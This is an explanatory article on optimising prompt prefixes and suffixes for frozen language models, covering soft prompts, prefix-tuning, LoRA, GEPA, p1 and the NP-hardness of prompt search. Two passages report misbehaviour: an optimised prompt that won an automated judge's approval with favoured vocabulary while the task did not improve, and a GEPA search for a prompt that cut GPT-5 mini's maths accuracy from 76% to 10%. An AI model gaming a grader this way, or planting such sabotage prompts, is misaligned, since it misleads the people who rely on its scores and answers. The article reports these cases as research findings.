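# Optimising a prompt prefix or suffix as a learnable parameter: what it can and cannot control in a language model

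## What does it mean to treat part of a prompt as a parameter?

A prompt is the text a language model responds to. In most applications, part of the prompt stays the same between requests, such as a system prompt that sets out the model's task and manner, or a line of instructions after each question. Prompt optimisation treats this constant part as something to tune. A search procedure tries different versions, scores the model's answers and keeps the best version. The model is called frozen because its weights, the numbers inside it, do not change. The tuned text is called the prompt fragment, and it is a prefix if it comes before the user's query or a suffix if it comes after.

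The main alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by further training. A fragment takes much less storage than a new set of weights and is much easier to swap. Whether a fragment can produce the same behaviour as fine-tuning depends on how the model processes its input.

### What the model computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. A program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Prompting relies on the same mechanism. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*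 and a cue for the answer, "Charles" is a likely next word, and "Darwin" is likely to follow it.

The fragment $p$, the query $x$ and the answer $y$ therefore form one sequence. A transformer, the standard design for these models, has no built-in separation between them, as Petrov, Torr and Bibi point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). A model with weights $\theta$ assigns the answer a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid p, x)$.

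A transformer first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers looked up in a table (4,096 numbers per token in a typical model with 8 billion weights), and adds information about the token's position. These vectors pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

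Attention is a weighted sum. From the vector at position $i$ the layer computes a "query" vector $q_i$ (no relation to the user's query), and from every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values belong to the weights, so a fragment leaves them alone. It contributes extra positions, each with its own key and value, and later positions can draw on those.

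### The objective

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, state the problem in one line. Given a collection of queries $D$ and a score $r(x, y)$ for each answer, find

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p,\, x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big]$$

The objective is to choose the fragment that gives the model's answers the highest average score, over both the queries and the randomness of sampling. In the experiments, $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

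Nobody can compute that average exactly, so most optimisers maximise the mean score on a finite set of example queries, as *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) writes it, with a separate test set held back to check the result. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) adds a limit on the number of rollouts, which are scored runs of the model on a task. It also covers systems that call a model several times, where the optimiser tunes one prompt per call. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) argues that the search methods all pursue this objective and differ only in how they infer an improvement from past runs.

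Fine-tuning uses the same formula but holds $p$ fixed and maximises over $\theta$. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (Bo, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the prompt a "special parameter" and defines a single loss over both $p$ and $\theta$. The two also interact. When Bo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a poorly chosen prompt in the training examples, it could perform worse than with prompt optimisation alone. *P^2O* (2026) alternates between optimising the prompt and the weights, using prompt templates only for the hard queries on which ordinary training gets little signal.

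Prompt text can't be adjusted in the same way as weights. Weights are continuous, so training can change them slightly in the direction that improves the score, but readable text is made of discrete words and has no such direction. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that one line of instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition may do very little. Capping a prompt's length therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on how far the model's output probabilities drift from where they began, whereas weight training often includes a penalty that limits this drift directly.

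### Text prompts, soft prompts and prefix-tuning

A fragment need not consist of words. Researchers use three forms, and they differ in what the optimiser may set.

- A **text prompt** is a sequence of ordinary tokens from the vocabulary. Papers often call it a hard or discrete prompt.
- A **soft prompt** replaces the embeddings of those tokens with learned vectors, which need not match any word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, join a small matrix of such vectors to the embedded query and train only that matrix.
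- **Prefix-tuning**, which Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, introduced, sets the vectors at the fragment's positions in every layer as well as at the input.

Each form can reproduce the one before it. A soft prompt reproduces a text prompt when its vectors are set to the embeddings of the text's tokens, since the model then receives exactly the same input. A learned soft prompt usually can't be converted exactly back into text, because the vocabulary has only tens or hundreds of thousands of token embeddings in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a learned vector will almost never match one.

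Prefix-tuning can reproduce the effect of any soft prompt. A soft prompt fixes the vectors at the input, and the model computes the fragment's vectors at every later layer from those. Recording these vectors in a single run and installing them as the prefix gives every later position the same keys and values to attend to. The same recorded vectors work for every query because, in a model that works from left to right, positions in a prefix never depend on the query that follows (positions in a suffix would). A soft prompt cannot reproduce every tuned prefix, because prefix-tuning can set vectors at the tenth layer that no choice of input vectors would have produced there.

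Petrov and colleagues compare how many outputs a single text token and a single learned vector can produce. If the model always picks its most likely next token, one text token before an empty query can lead to at most $V$ different outputs, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. They construct a transformer in which one learned vector can select any of the $V^N$ possible sequences of $N$ tokens. Its weights are designed for the purpose, so the theorem shows what the architecture permits but not what a given trained model will do. They also tested LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. Its 32,000 tokens, used one at a time, led to 24,426 distinct completions, while a non-exhaustive search over single vectors found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences. The search therefore found nearly twice as many outputs for vectors as for tokens, far short of an exponential advantage.

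More expressive forms are not necessarily easier to train. Li and Liang got unstable results when they updated the prefix vectors directly, so they generated them from a smaller matrix through a large feedforward network, then discarded the matrix and network after training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *LoRA*, which introduced a rival method, that prefix-tuning's performance did not rise steadily as they added trainable numbers. A text prompt works with any model that accepts text, including those offered only as a paid service, whereas the other forms require access to the model's internals.

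### One fragment for all queries, or one for each

The objective above is to find a single fragment for every query in $D$, which is a compromise. Suppose fragment A gets 80% on one type of query and 40% on another, and fragment B does the opposite. With equal numbers of each type, either fragment averages 60%, while a system that chose the better fragment for each query would get 80%.

Gao and colleagues found this effect with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. On a set of 64 instruction-following tasks, where a good system prompt tends to help with all of them, optimisation raised the score steadily. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the training score stayed flat. When they optimised a prompt for one AIME problem at a time, the score rose on problems where it varied enough between candidate prompts. But a prompt that helped with one problem hurt on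 another, so the candidates' scores over the full set were nearly identical.

One response is to tune the prompt separately for each query, which is the problem *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) sets itself. Another is to train a prompter: a second model that rewrites each query, or writes a fragment for it, before the frozen model receives it. Bo and colleagues write this as $p_i = G_\phi(\tilde{p}, x_i)$, where $\tilde{p}$ is a common starting prompt and $\phi$ stands for the prompter's own weights. (Gao and colleagues also train a model to write prompts, but it never receives the query, so its product is still one shared fragment.)

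Using a prompter changes what an experiment measures. In Bo and colleagues' system, the prompter is a language model with billions of weights, trained on the task. A capable prompter could work out part of the answer and put it in the fragment. A high score would then be evidence about the prompter as much as about what prompts can get a frozen model to do, so results for a prompter should be considered separately from results for a fixed fragment.

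### Ways of changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts from example queries with reference answers. Training adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of each token of the reference answer, given the query and the tokens before it:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each example specifies the answer token by token, so it carries a lot of information. Soft prompts and prefix-tuning use the same objective, and training updates only the learned vectors.

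LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. Hu and colleagues freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and add to it a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$, and train only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-1 addition has 8,192 trainable parameters. After training, the product can be added to $W_0$, so the model keeps its original size and speed. LoRA counts as fine-tuning here because it changes the model's effective weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that it matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets but falls behind when the data exceed its capacity. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different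 structure, even when they score equally well.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without reference answers. The model samples its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the formulation of *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the update direction for a query is the average of $r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over sampled answers, and the common algorithms differ in how they estimate this average and how heavily they weight each query. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same query and compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. Reinforcement learning is the closest counterpart to prompt optimisation because both maximise the same expected reward using the same kind of sampled answers.

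The table compares the number of trainable quantities for a model with 8 billion weights, taking vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers.

| What the optimiser sets | Trainable quantities |
|---|---|
| Text prompt, 20 tokens | 20 choices from the vocabulary |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers |
| Prefix-tuning, 20 positions, one vector per layer | 81,920 × 32 = 2,621,440 numbers |
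| LoRA of rank 1 on every weight matrix | about 3 million numbers |
| Full fine-tuning | about 8 billion numbers |

The soft prompt has roughly one trainable number for every 100,000 weights. Lester and colleagues give an example with an even lower ratio, 5 vectors (20,480 numbers) for a model with 11 billion weights.

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to what a method can teach a model. The prefix and the rank-1 LoRA in the table are almost the same size, yet Petrov and colleagues found tasks that a model can learn by training the same number of weights but not by training a prefix. A small number of parameters can also be enough, because some training runs supply little information. Thinking Machines estimate that a reinforcement learning run on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each, supplies at most about 320,000 bits if every answer yields one bit. A prompt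 of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 300 bits, and one of 2,000 tokens about 30,000. Text prompts of these lengths can therefore hold much less than such a run could supply, although a prompt may need to hold very little if the ability is already in the weights.

### Three senses of control

Claims that a prompt can or cannot "control" a model often talk past each other, because the word covers at least three different achievements.

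**Forcing one output** means fixing a query $x$ and a target answer $y^*$, then searching for a fragment $p$ that makes $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid p, x)$ high. The fragment may be gibberish, and each new target may need a new one. As Wahi notes, a softmax model gives every finite sequence of tokens some positive probability unless the sampling rules exclude it, so the question is whether a fragment can raise a tiny probability to a useful one. Success shows that such a fragment exists for one query, but the same fragment may not help with another.

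When the goal is **doing a task well**, the objective is the one stated earlier, the average score over many queries with one fragment. Any wording is acceptable if the answers score well, so the result depends on how well the score measures the task. In a production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an automated judge approved the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt contained vocabulary the judge favoured, but the model's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change.

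A prompt can be optimised to make a model show a trait, such as caution, a political leaning or a tendency to give short answers, wherever it is relevant, including on queries unlike any in the optimisation set. Sometimes no single answer can be right or wrong, and the target is a distribution of answers. *General Social Agents* (2025), which uses language models to simulate human subjects, treats the prompt as a parameter $\theta$ and chooses it to minimise $d(P, \hat{P}_\theta)$, the distance between the distribution of people's answers, $P$, and the distribution of the model's answers, $\hat{P}_\theta$. If 60% of people pick option A, a prompt that makes the model always pick A matches the most common human answer but not the distribution.

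## How is the best fragment found?

The search method depends on whether the fragment consists of vectors or words. Vectors can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, can improve them. Because words can't change gradually, methods for text prompts propose new wordings, test them and keep the better ones. These methods differ mainly in where the proposals come from and which prompt they revise next.

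### Training a soft prompt

Take a soft prompt $P$ of 20 vectors, a query $x$ and a reference answer $y$. One training step goes as follows.

1. A program looks up the embeddings of the query's tokens and puts the 20 vectors in front of them.
2. The frozen model processes the sequence and assigns a probability to each token of the reference answer. The loss $L$ is minus the log-probability of the whole answer, so it is small when the answer is likely.
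3. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input. It yields the gradient $\nabla_P L$, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each number in the soft prompt rose.
4. The optimiser takes a small step in the opposite direction, $P \leftarrow P - \eta \nabla_P L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It leaves the weights $\theta$ alone.

Lester and colleagues trained prompts for T5, a family of Google models, over 30,000 steps, averaging the loss over 32 examples at each step. They used a learning rate of 0.3, compared with 0.001 when they fine-tuned the same models.

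The model's layers stay fixed, but the gradient still has to pass through all of them to reach the soft prompt. Training a fragment therefore saves much more storage than time. In Li and Liang's experiments, prefix-tuning trained about 0.1% as many parameters as fine-tuning, but a pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours, compared with 0.3 hours for fine-tuning.

Lester and colleagues compared starting the vectors from random numbers, from the embeddings of common words, and from the embeddings of the task's possible answers. The answer words worked best on the smaller models and random numbers worst, but the differences disappeared at 11 billion weights. When a vector started from an answer word, that word's embedding was often still the nearest one in the vocabulary after training.

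Li and Liang found that the prefix's starting values matter most when training data are scarce. Random values gave low and erratic scores, while the vectors that the model computes for real words gave much better ones. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", did slightly better than unrelated ones such as "elephant", but even "elephant" beat random values. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting with the kind of vectors the model normally processes, and only a little from the word's meaning.

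Length is the other main choice. Lester and colleagues tried 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one to do well, and going beyond 20 added little, but the largest model did well with just one. For prefix-tuning, Li and Liang got the best results with about 200 positions when summarising news articles and about 10 when describing data tables. Longer prefixes lowered the training loss but slightly worsened the test scores, a sign that the extra vectors were overfitting to chance features of the training examples.

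The position of the trained vectors had a smaller effect. Li and Liang tried placing them between the query and the answer instead of before both. On restaurant descriptions, the best score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, fell from 69.7 to 67.9. They suggest the score fell because vectors placed after the query can influence only the answer, not how the model processes the query.

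Prefix-tuning has a difficulty that soft prompts mostly avoid. In Li and Liang's unstable runs with direct updates, the outcome depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values. The feedforward network that they added expands each row of a narrower matrix $P'$ into a row of the prefix $P$:

$$P_i = \mathrm{MLP}(P'_i)$$

The network turns row $i$ of $P'$, which has 512 numbers for the table task and 800 for summarisation, into the vectors for position $i$ at all layers. Training adjusts both $P'$ and the network. All positions share the network, so updating it changes the whole prefix in a coordinated way, which may be why training became more stable. Lester and colleagues didn't need the extra network for soft prompts.

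Gradient descent can also fail because of the frozen model itself. The original T5 was trained to fill gaps in text, with targets that always began with a special marker. Fine-tuning easily overrides this behaviour, but with soft prompts, several mid-sized models never learned to output a valid answer on many tasks and scored 0% on them. Lester and colleagues fixed this by training T5 on ordinary text continuation for 100,000 more steps before freezing it.

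### Why words need a different search

Suppose a text prompt contains the word "briefly". The gradient at that position gives a direction in which the loss falls, but a small step in that direction lands on a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Rounding to the nearest word usually brings back "briefly". The gradient describes the loss only near the starting point, so it may be inaccurate over a step long enough to reach another word. Trying every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ prompts of 20 tokens.

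The gradient can still help to shortlist replacements. If a token has embedding $e$ and a possible replacement has embedding $e'$, the estimated change in the loss is

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

A program can compute this estimate for the whole vocabulary with little computation, run the model on the few most promising replacements, and keep one if it lowers the true loss. AutoPrompt (2020) is an early method of this kind. Li and Liang describe it as a search for trigger words that bring out sentiment judgements or factual knowledge when added to each input. The approach needs access to the model's internals, and the prompts it finds are hard to interpret.

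Later methods have a language model propose the wording, which keeps the prompts readable and works on models available only as a service. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) summarises the main ones. In APE, a language model infers instructions from example inputs and outputs, and the program keeps the instructions that score highest. In OPRO, the model also receives earlier prompts with their scores and tries to write a better one, but a score alone doesn't show why a prompt failed.

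In ProTeGi (2023), a language model criticises the current prompt using examples on which the prompt failed, then edits the prompt to address the criticism. ProTeGi calls this criticism a "textual gradient" because it suggests a direction for the next change. The analogy is loose, because a true gradient guarantees that a small enough step lowers the loss, while a written criticism may be mistaken. TextGrad (2024) passes such criticism back through systems with several components, much as backpropagation passes derivatives back through layers.

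### GEPA

*GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written feedback with an evolutionary search. It can optimise a system that calls a model several times with a different prompt for each call, but the single-prompt case is enough to explain the method.

The algorithm first splits the training examples into a feedback set, used to revise prompts, and a selection set, used to compare them. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts, which initially contains only the original prompt and its score on every selection example. Each round has six steps.

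1. Choose a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run the model with this prompt on a minibatch of three feedback examples, and record the traces: the model's reasoning, its tool calls and its outputs.
3. Score each run and collect written feedback on it, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the instructions that the answer violated.
4. Give the current prompt, the traces and the feedback to a language model called the reflector, which writes a revised prompt.
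5. Run the revised prompt on the same three examples, and discard it unless the average score has improved.
6. If it has improved, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set. If a system has several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.

The feedback varies with the task. On HotpotQA, where the system must find several Wikipedia documents before answering, the feedback lists the relevant documents still missing at each stage. On a privacy task, it gives separate scores for answer quality and for leaking personal information. The reflector is also instructed to write down any "niche and domain specific factual information about the task", along with any strategy that might generalise, so GEPA's prompts tend to contain facts as well as advice.

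One of the HotpotQA prompts started as a single line telling the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA's version runs to several hundred words and tells the model to use the second search to look for missing information instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

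A gain on three examples can easily be luck, so step 5 is only a quick filter before the full test in step 6. The full tests use most of the budget. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 8B, an open model, GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 rollouts per task in total, but reached its best prompt after only 79 to 737 rollouts on feedback examples.

### Choosing which prompt to revise

In step 1, GEPA chooses the parent from the prompts that have the best score on at least one selection example. If it always chose the prompt with the best average score, the search could keep revising one prompt that it can't improve further, while ignoring a prompt with a lower average that succeeds on an example where the first one fails.

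Suppose the pool has three prompts, and the selection set has four tasks scored from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.575 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.575 |

A and C tie for the best score on task 1, A is best on tasks 2 and 3, and B is best on task 4, so all three qualify at first. GEPA then removes any prompt that another one dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C. A is now best on three tasks and B on one. GEPA picks a parent at random in proportion to these counts, so it picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4.

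B and C have the same average, but only B beats A on any task. Suppose GEPA picks B and the reflector revises it into D, which keeps the 0.9 on task 4 and scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 on the others. D's average of 0.70 is higher than A's, but a search that always revised the prompt with the highest average would never have tried revising B.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The original prompts averaged 48.8. Always revising the best prompt raised the average to 54.9, keeping a group of the top four raised it to 54.0, and GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, always revising the best prompt lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4.

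They also compared complete optimisers on six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, under similar rollout budgets. The average rose from 53.0 to 59.1 with TextGrad and to 65.2 with GEPA. MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples, reached 58.7. (With Qwen3 8B, GEPA also beat reinforcement learning by about 6 points on average.)

An optional merge step combines two candidates that have improved different prompts in the same system. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by another point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two. Agrawal and colleagues used the same merge timing for both models and suspect it was wrong for Qwen3 8B.

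The search works equally well for a harmful goal if someone reverses the score. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for a prompt that lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy on competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt kept the original instructions but mixed in trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

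### What the reflector should receive

GEPA bases each revision on a handful of examples, so the choice of examples could matter a great deal. Zhou and Cheng tested nine ways of choosing and using them. Their search resembles GEPA's, and Qwen3.5-9B both answers the questions and revises the prompts. In each of 20 rounds, the model answers 20 training questions using the chosen prompt. It then writes five revisions of that prompt, each based on three of those answers. The program tests each revision on the same three questions it was based on. If any revisions improve on the chosen prompt, the best one gets a full test on up to 150 held-back calibration examples.

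In one variant, the reflector received only failures. In others, it received a random mixture, a balanced mixture of failures and successes, or no examples. The table gives the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five datasets and for LiveBench-Math alone.

| What the reflector received | Average gain | Gain on LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 33.7 |
| Failures and successes, balanced | 7.5 | 28.2 |
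| Examples in every second round | 5.2 | 12.6 |
| No examples, but revisions tested on examples | 4.5 | 12.2 |
| Random mixture | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| No examples, and no small test before the full one | 1.4 | 6.8 |

Using failures alone gives the best overall result, but almost entirely because of LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, failures alone gained about 1.5 points on average, against 3.3 for giving examples in every second round. Answer length may also explain part of the LiveBench-Math gain. The scoring there counted answers over the 4,096-token limit as failures, so a prompt could raise accuracy just by getting the model to finish within the limit.

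In the two rows without examples, adding the small test raised the average gain from 1.4 to 4.5 points, even though the reflector still saw no examples when writing its revisions. This suggests that testing can matter as much as the evidence behind a proposal. With the same kind of examples, asking a language model to pick the best of five revisions gave an average gain of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 from running all five.

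Zhou and Cheng also compared telling the reflector to write down facts from the examples, as GEPA does, with forbidding it. Telling it to do so scored 6.2 points higher on HotpotQA but 2.2 points lower on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Facts about the kinds of documents a question needs may carry over to new questions, but facts from one olympiad problem rarely help with another.

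These differences are somewhat uncertain because Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once per dataset. Even when a search kept the original prompt, its measured accuracy differed from the baseline by up to about 1.4 points. A larger problem was that scores during the search didn't always predict scores afterwards. On IFBench, the average gain was 10.7 points on the calibration examples and 2.9 on the test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, calibration scores rose by 4.9 points while test scores fell by 1.7. An optimiser that tries many prompts and keeps the highest scorer will tend to pick one whose score was partly due to luck.

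### When all the prompts score about the same

Choosing different evidence doesn't help if the optimiser can't distinguish good prompts from bad ones. Gao and colleagues attributed their failure on the full set of AIME problems to this. Their optimiser, p1, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes several system prompts at each step. The prompts' scores differ partly because some prompts are better and partly because the frozen model happened to sample better answers for some of them.

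For a single question, let $p_n$ be the true probability of a correct answer under prompt $n$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over $N$ prompts. If the optimiser samples $M$ answers per prompt, the expected variance of the measured scores is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{s^2}{M} + d^2$$

Here $s^2$ is the average of $p_n(1-p_n)$ over the prompts, so the first term measures random variation from sampling. The second term, $d^2$, is the average of $(p_n-\bar p)^2$ and measures real differences between the prompts, so only it contains anything to learn. More samples shrink the first term, but the number needed grows quickly as the target error falls. If two prompts have true success rates of 50% and 52%, then with 30 answers each, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, and the better prompt will often appear worse. Reducing the error to 1 point takes about 5,000 answers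 per prompt.

Gao and colleagues measured the real differences between prompts and the sampling noise, using 16 system prompts and 128 answers per prompt to each question. The real differences were larger than the noise on the IFBench training tasks but smaller on AIME. Adding more questions didn't increase the ratio of real differences to noise. On IFBench, both shrank at about the same rate as the dataset grew, so the ratio stayed constant. On AIME, the real differences shrank faster because the prompts' opposite effects on different problems cancelled out.

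Their remedy is to train on less data. p1 searches for the small subset of questions, two by default, on which the prompts' true scores vary most. It first subtracts the estimated sampling noise, because otherwise it would favour questions with a success rate near 50%, where that noise is largest. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on competition problems from later contests. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

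| Problems used for training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Nov 2025 | HMMT Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| All 30, reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| All 30, GEPA | 46.9 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 27.1 |
| Problems 1 and 23, p1 | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
| Problems 17 and 27, p1 | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| Problem 25 alone, p1 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

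Two well-chosen problems therefore produced a better prompt than all 30. Little in that prompt is specific to those two problems. It tells the model to think aloud without skipping steps, and to include its doubts, dead ends and alternative approaches. GEPA's prompt, by contrast, contains a passage about line segments of fixed length between the two axes, which is useful for very few problems.

The method is sensitive to the choice of subset. The second-best pair gave less than half the best pair's gain on AIME 2025, and training on problem 25 alone made the model worse on every test. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained at most about 2 points. On IFBench, where good prompts help with most tasks, filtering reduced the gain. Training on all 64 tasks gave 39.5%, the best 16 gave 37.4% and a single task gave 35.4%, compared with the original 35.0%. GEPA has also worked on AIME in other experiments.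 Agrawal and colleagues used it with a larger set of earlier problems and raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on the 2025 problems from 49.3% to 59.3%.

### Training a model to write prompts

GEPA depends on a reflector that already writes good prompts. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) tried to train that skill. Their advisor, a model with 9 billion weights, receives ten traces, each with a question, another model's answer and whether that answer was correct. It then writes one prompt for the whole task, whereas a prompter runs again for each query. Gao and colleagues' prompt-writing model works from a fixed instruction and never receives the frozen model's answers.

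The reward is the frozen model's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt, or −0.1 if the prompt is badly formatted. Singhal and colleagues trained the advisor with GRPO on 12,800 attempted prompts for each benchmark. To remove questions that prompts didn't affect, they ran strong and weak prompts on the training set and kept only the questions the model answered correctly more often with the strong prompts. This removed up to half the data on some benchmarks. The filter serves a similar purpose to p1's but keeps far more questions.

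The frozen model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort. The table gives its accuracy with prompts from the trained advisor and from two much larger models that received the same traces. Enigmata contains puzzles, BBEH contains hard reasoning questions, and PlanBench contains planning problems with stacks of blocks.

| Who wrote the prompt | Enigmata | BBEH | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
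| Trained 9B advisor | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% |

The advisor also beat GEPA and TextGrad on the first two benchmarks, although both used GPT-5.6 Sol to write revisions and chose their final prompt on a full validation set. GEPA and TextGrad did better on PlanBench, with 50.8% and 51.5%. The advisor was never trained to revise prompts, but when every model revised the same set of Enigmata prompts, it gained 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revising its own prompts gained the advisor less than 3 points on every benchmark.

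Much of this skill seems specific to the training conditions. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate advisor for each benchmark, so each had thousands of attempts at its own kind of problem, while the larger models had none. On JustLogic, a logic benchmark that no advisor had trained on, the advisors' prompts raised accuracy from 48.4% to between 53.0% and 54.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts reached 59.6%, and GEPA, which could search on the new task directly, reached 65.5%.

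Changing the frozen model also reduced the benefit. On Enigmata, the advisor's prompts improved gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, by 12.3 points. They improved GPT-5 nano by an average of 1.2 points and made three other models slightly worse.

Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b does much better at higher reasoning effort, because they believe prompts work mostly by guiding reasoning. One of the advisor's prompts includes instructions not to guess and to write out and verify every step. Part of the gain may therefore come from making a model on a low-effort setting reason for longer.

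### Why no method can guarantee the best prompt

None of these searches comes with a guarantee, and a theorem explains why one is unlikely. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a problem whose input is a transformer, a finite list of queries with reference answers, and a target loss. The question is whether some text prompt of polynomial length brings the average loss down to the target. Polynomial length means at most $c\,\ell^{\,d}$ tokens, where $\ell$ is the length of the longest answer and $c$ and $d$ are constants.

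Yu and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The prompt problem belongs to NP because anyone can check a proposed prompt by running the transformer on each query. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

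The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition has three parts joined by "or", such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every condition. Yu and colleagues show how to turn any such formula into a vocabulary, a transformer and a task, so that a good enough prompt exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

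Suppose a transformer treats the prompt as a list of truth values, such as "true, true, false", and gives the reference answer only if these values satisfy every condition in a logical formula. Finding the right prompt then means finding values that satisfy the formula. With 100 variables, there are about $10^{30}$ possible prompts. The problem remains NP-complete even if the task has a single query, and even if the model always outputs its most likely next token.

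This is a worst-case result. If the common belief is right, it rules out any fast method that succeeds for every transformer and task, including transformers built to encode logic puzzles. But a model trained on human text usually responds to instructions in roughly the way their wording suggests, so a sensible instruction is a good starting point, and an explanation of a failure often points to a useful edit. Settling for a good prompt rather than the best one wouldn't avoid the worst-case difficulty, since the theorem covers any target loss. In practice, though, optimisers only have to improve on their starting prompt, and GEPA often does so within a few hundred rollouts.

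The paper's bound on overfitting is similarly pessimistic. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, prompts of at most $L$ tokens and $N$ examples, the share of examples on which a prompt succeeds differs from its true success rate by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

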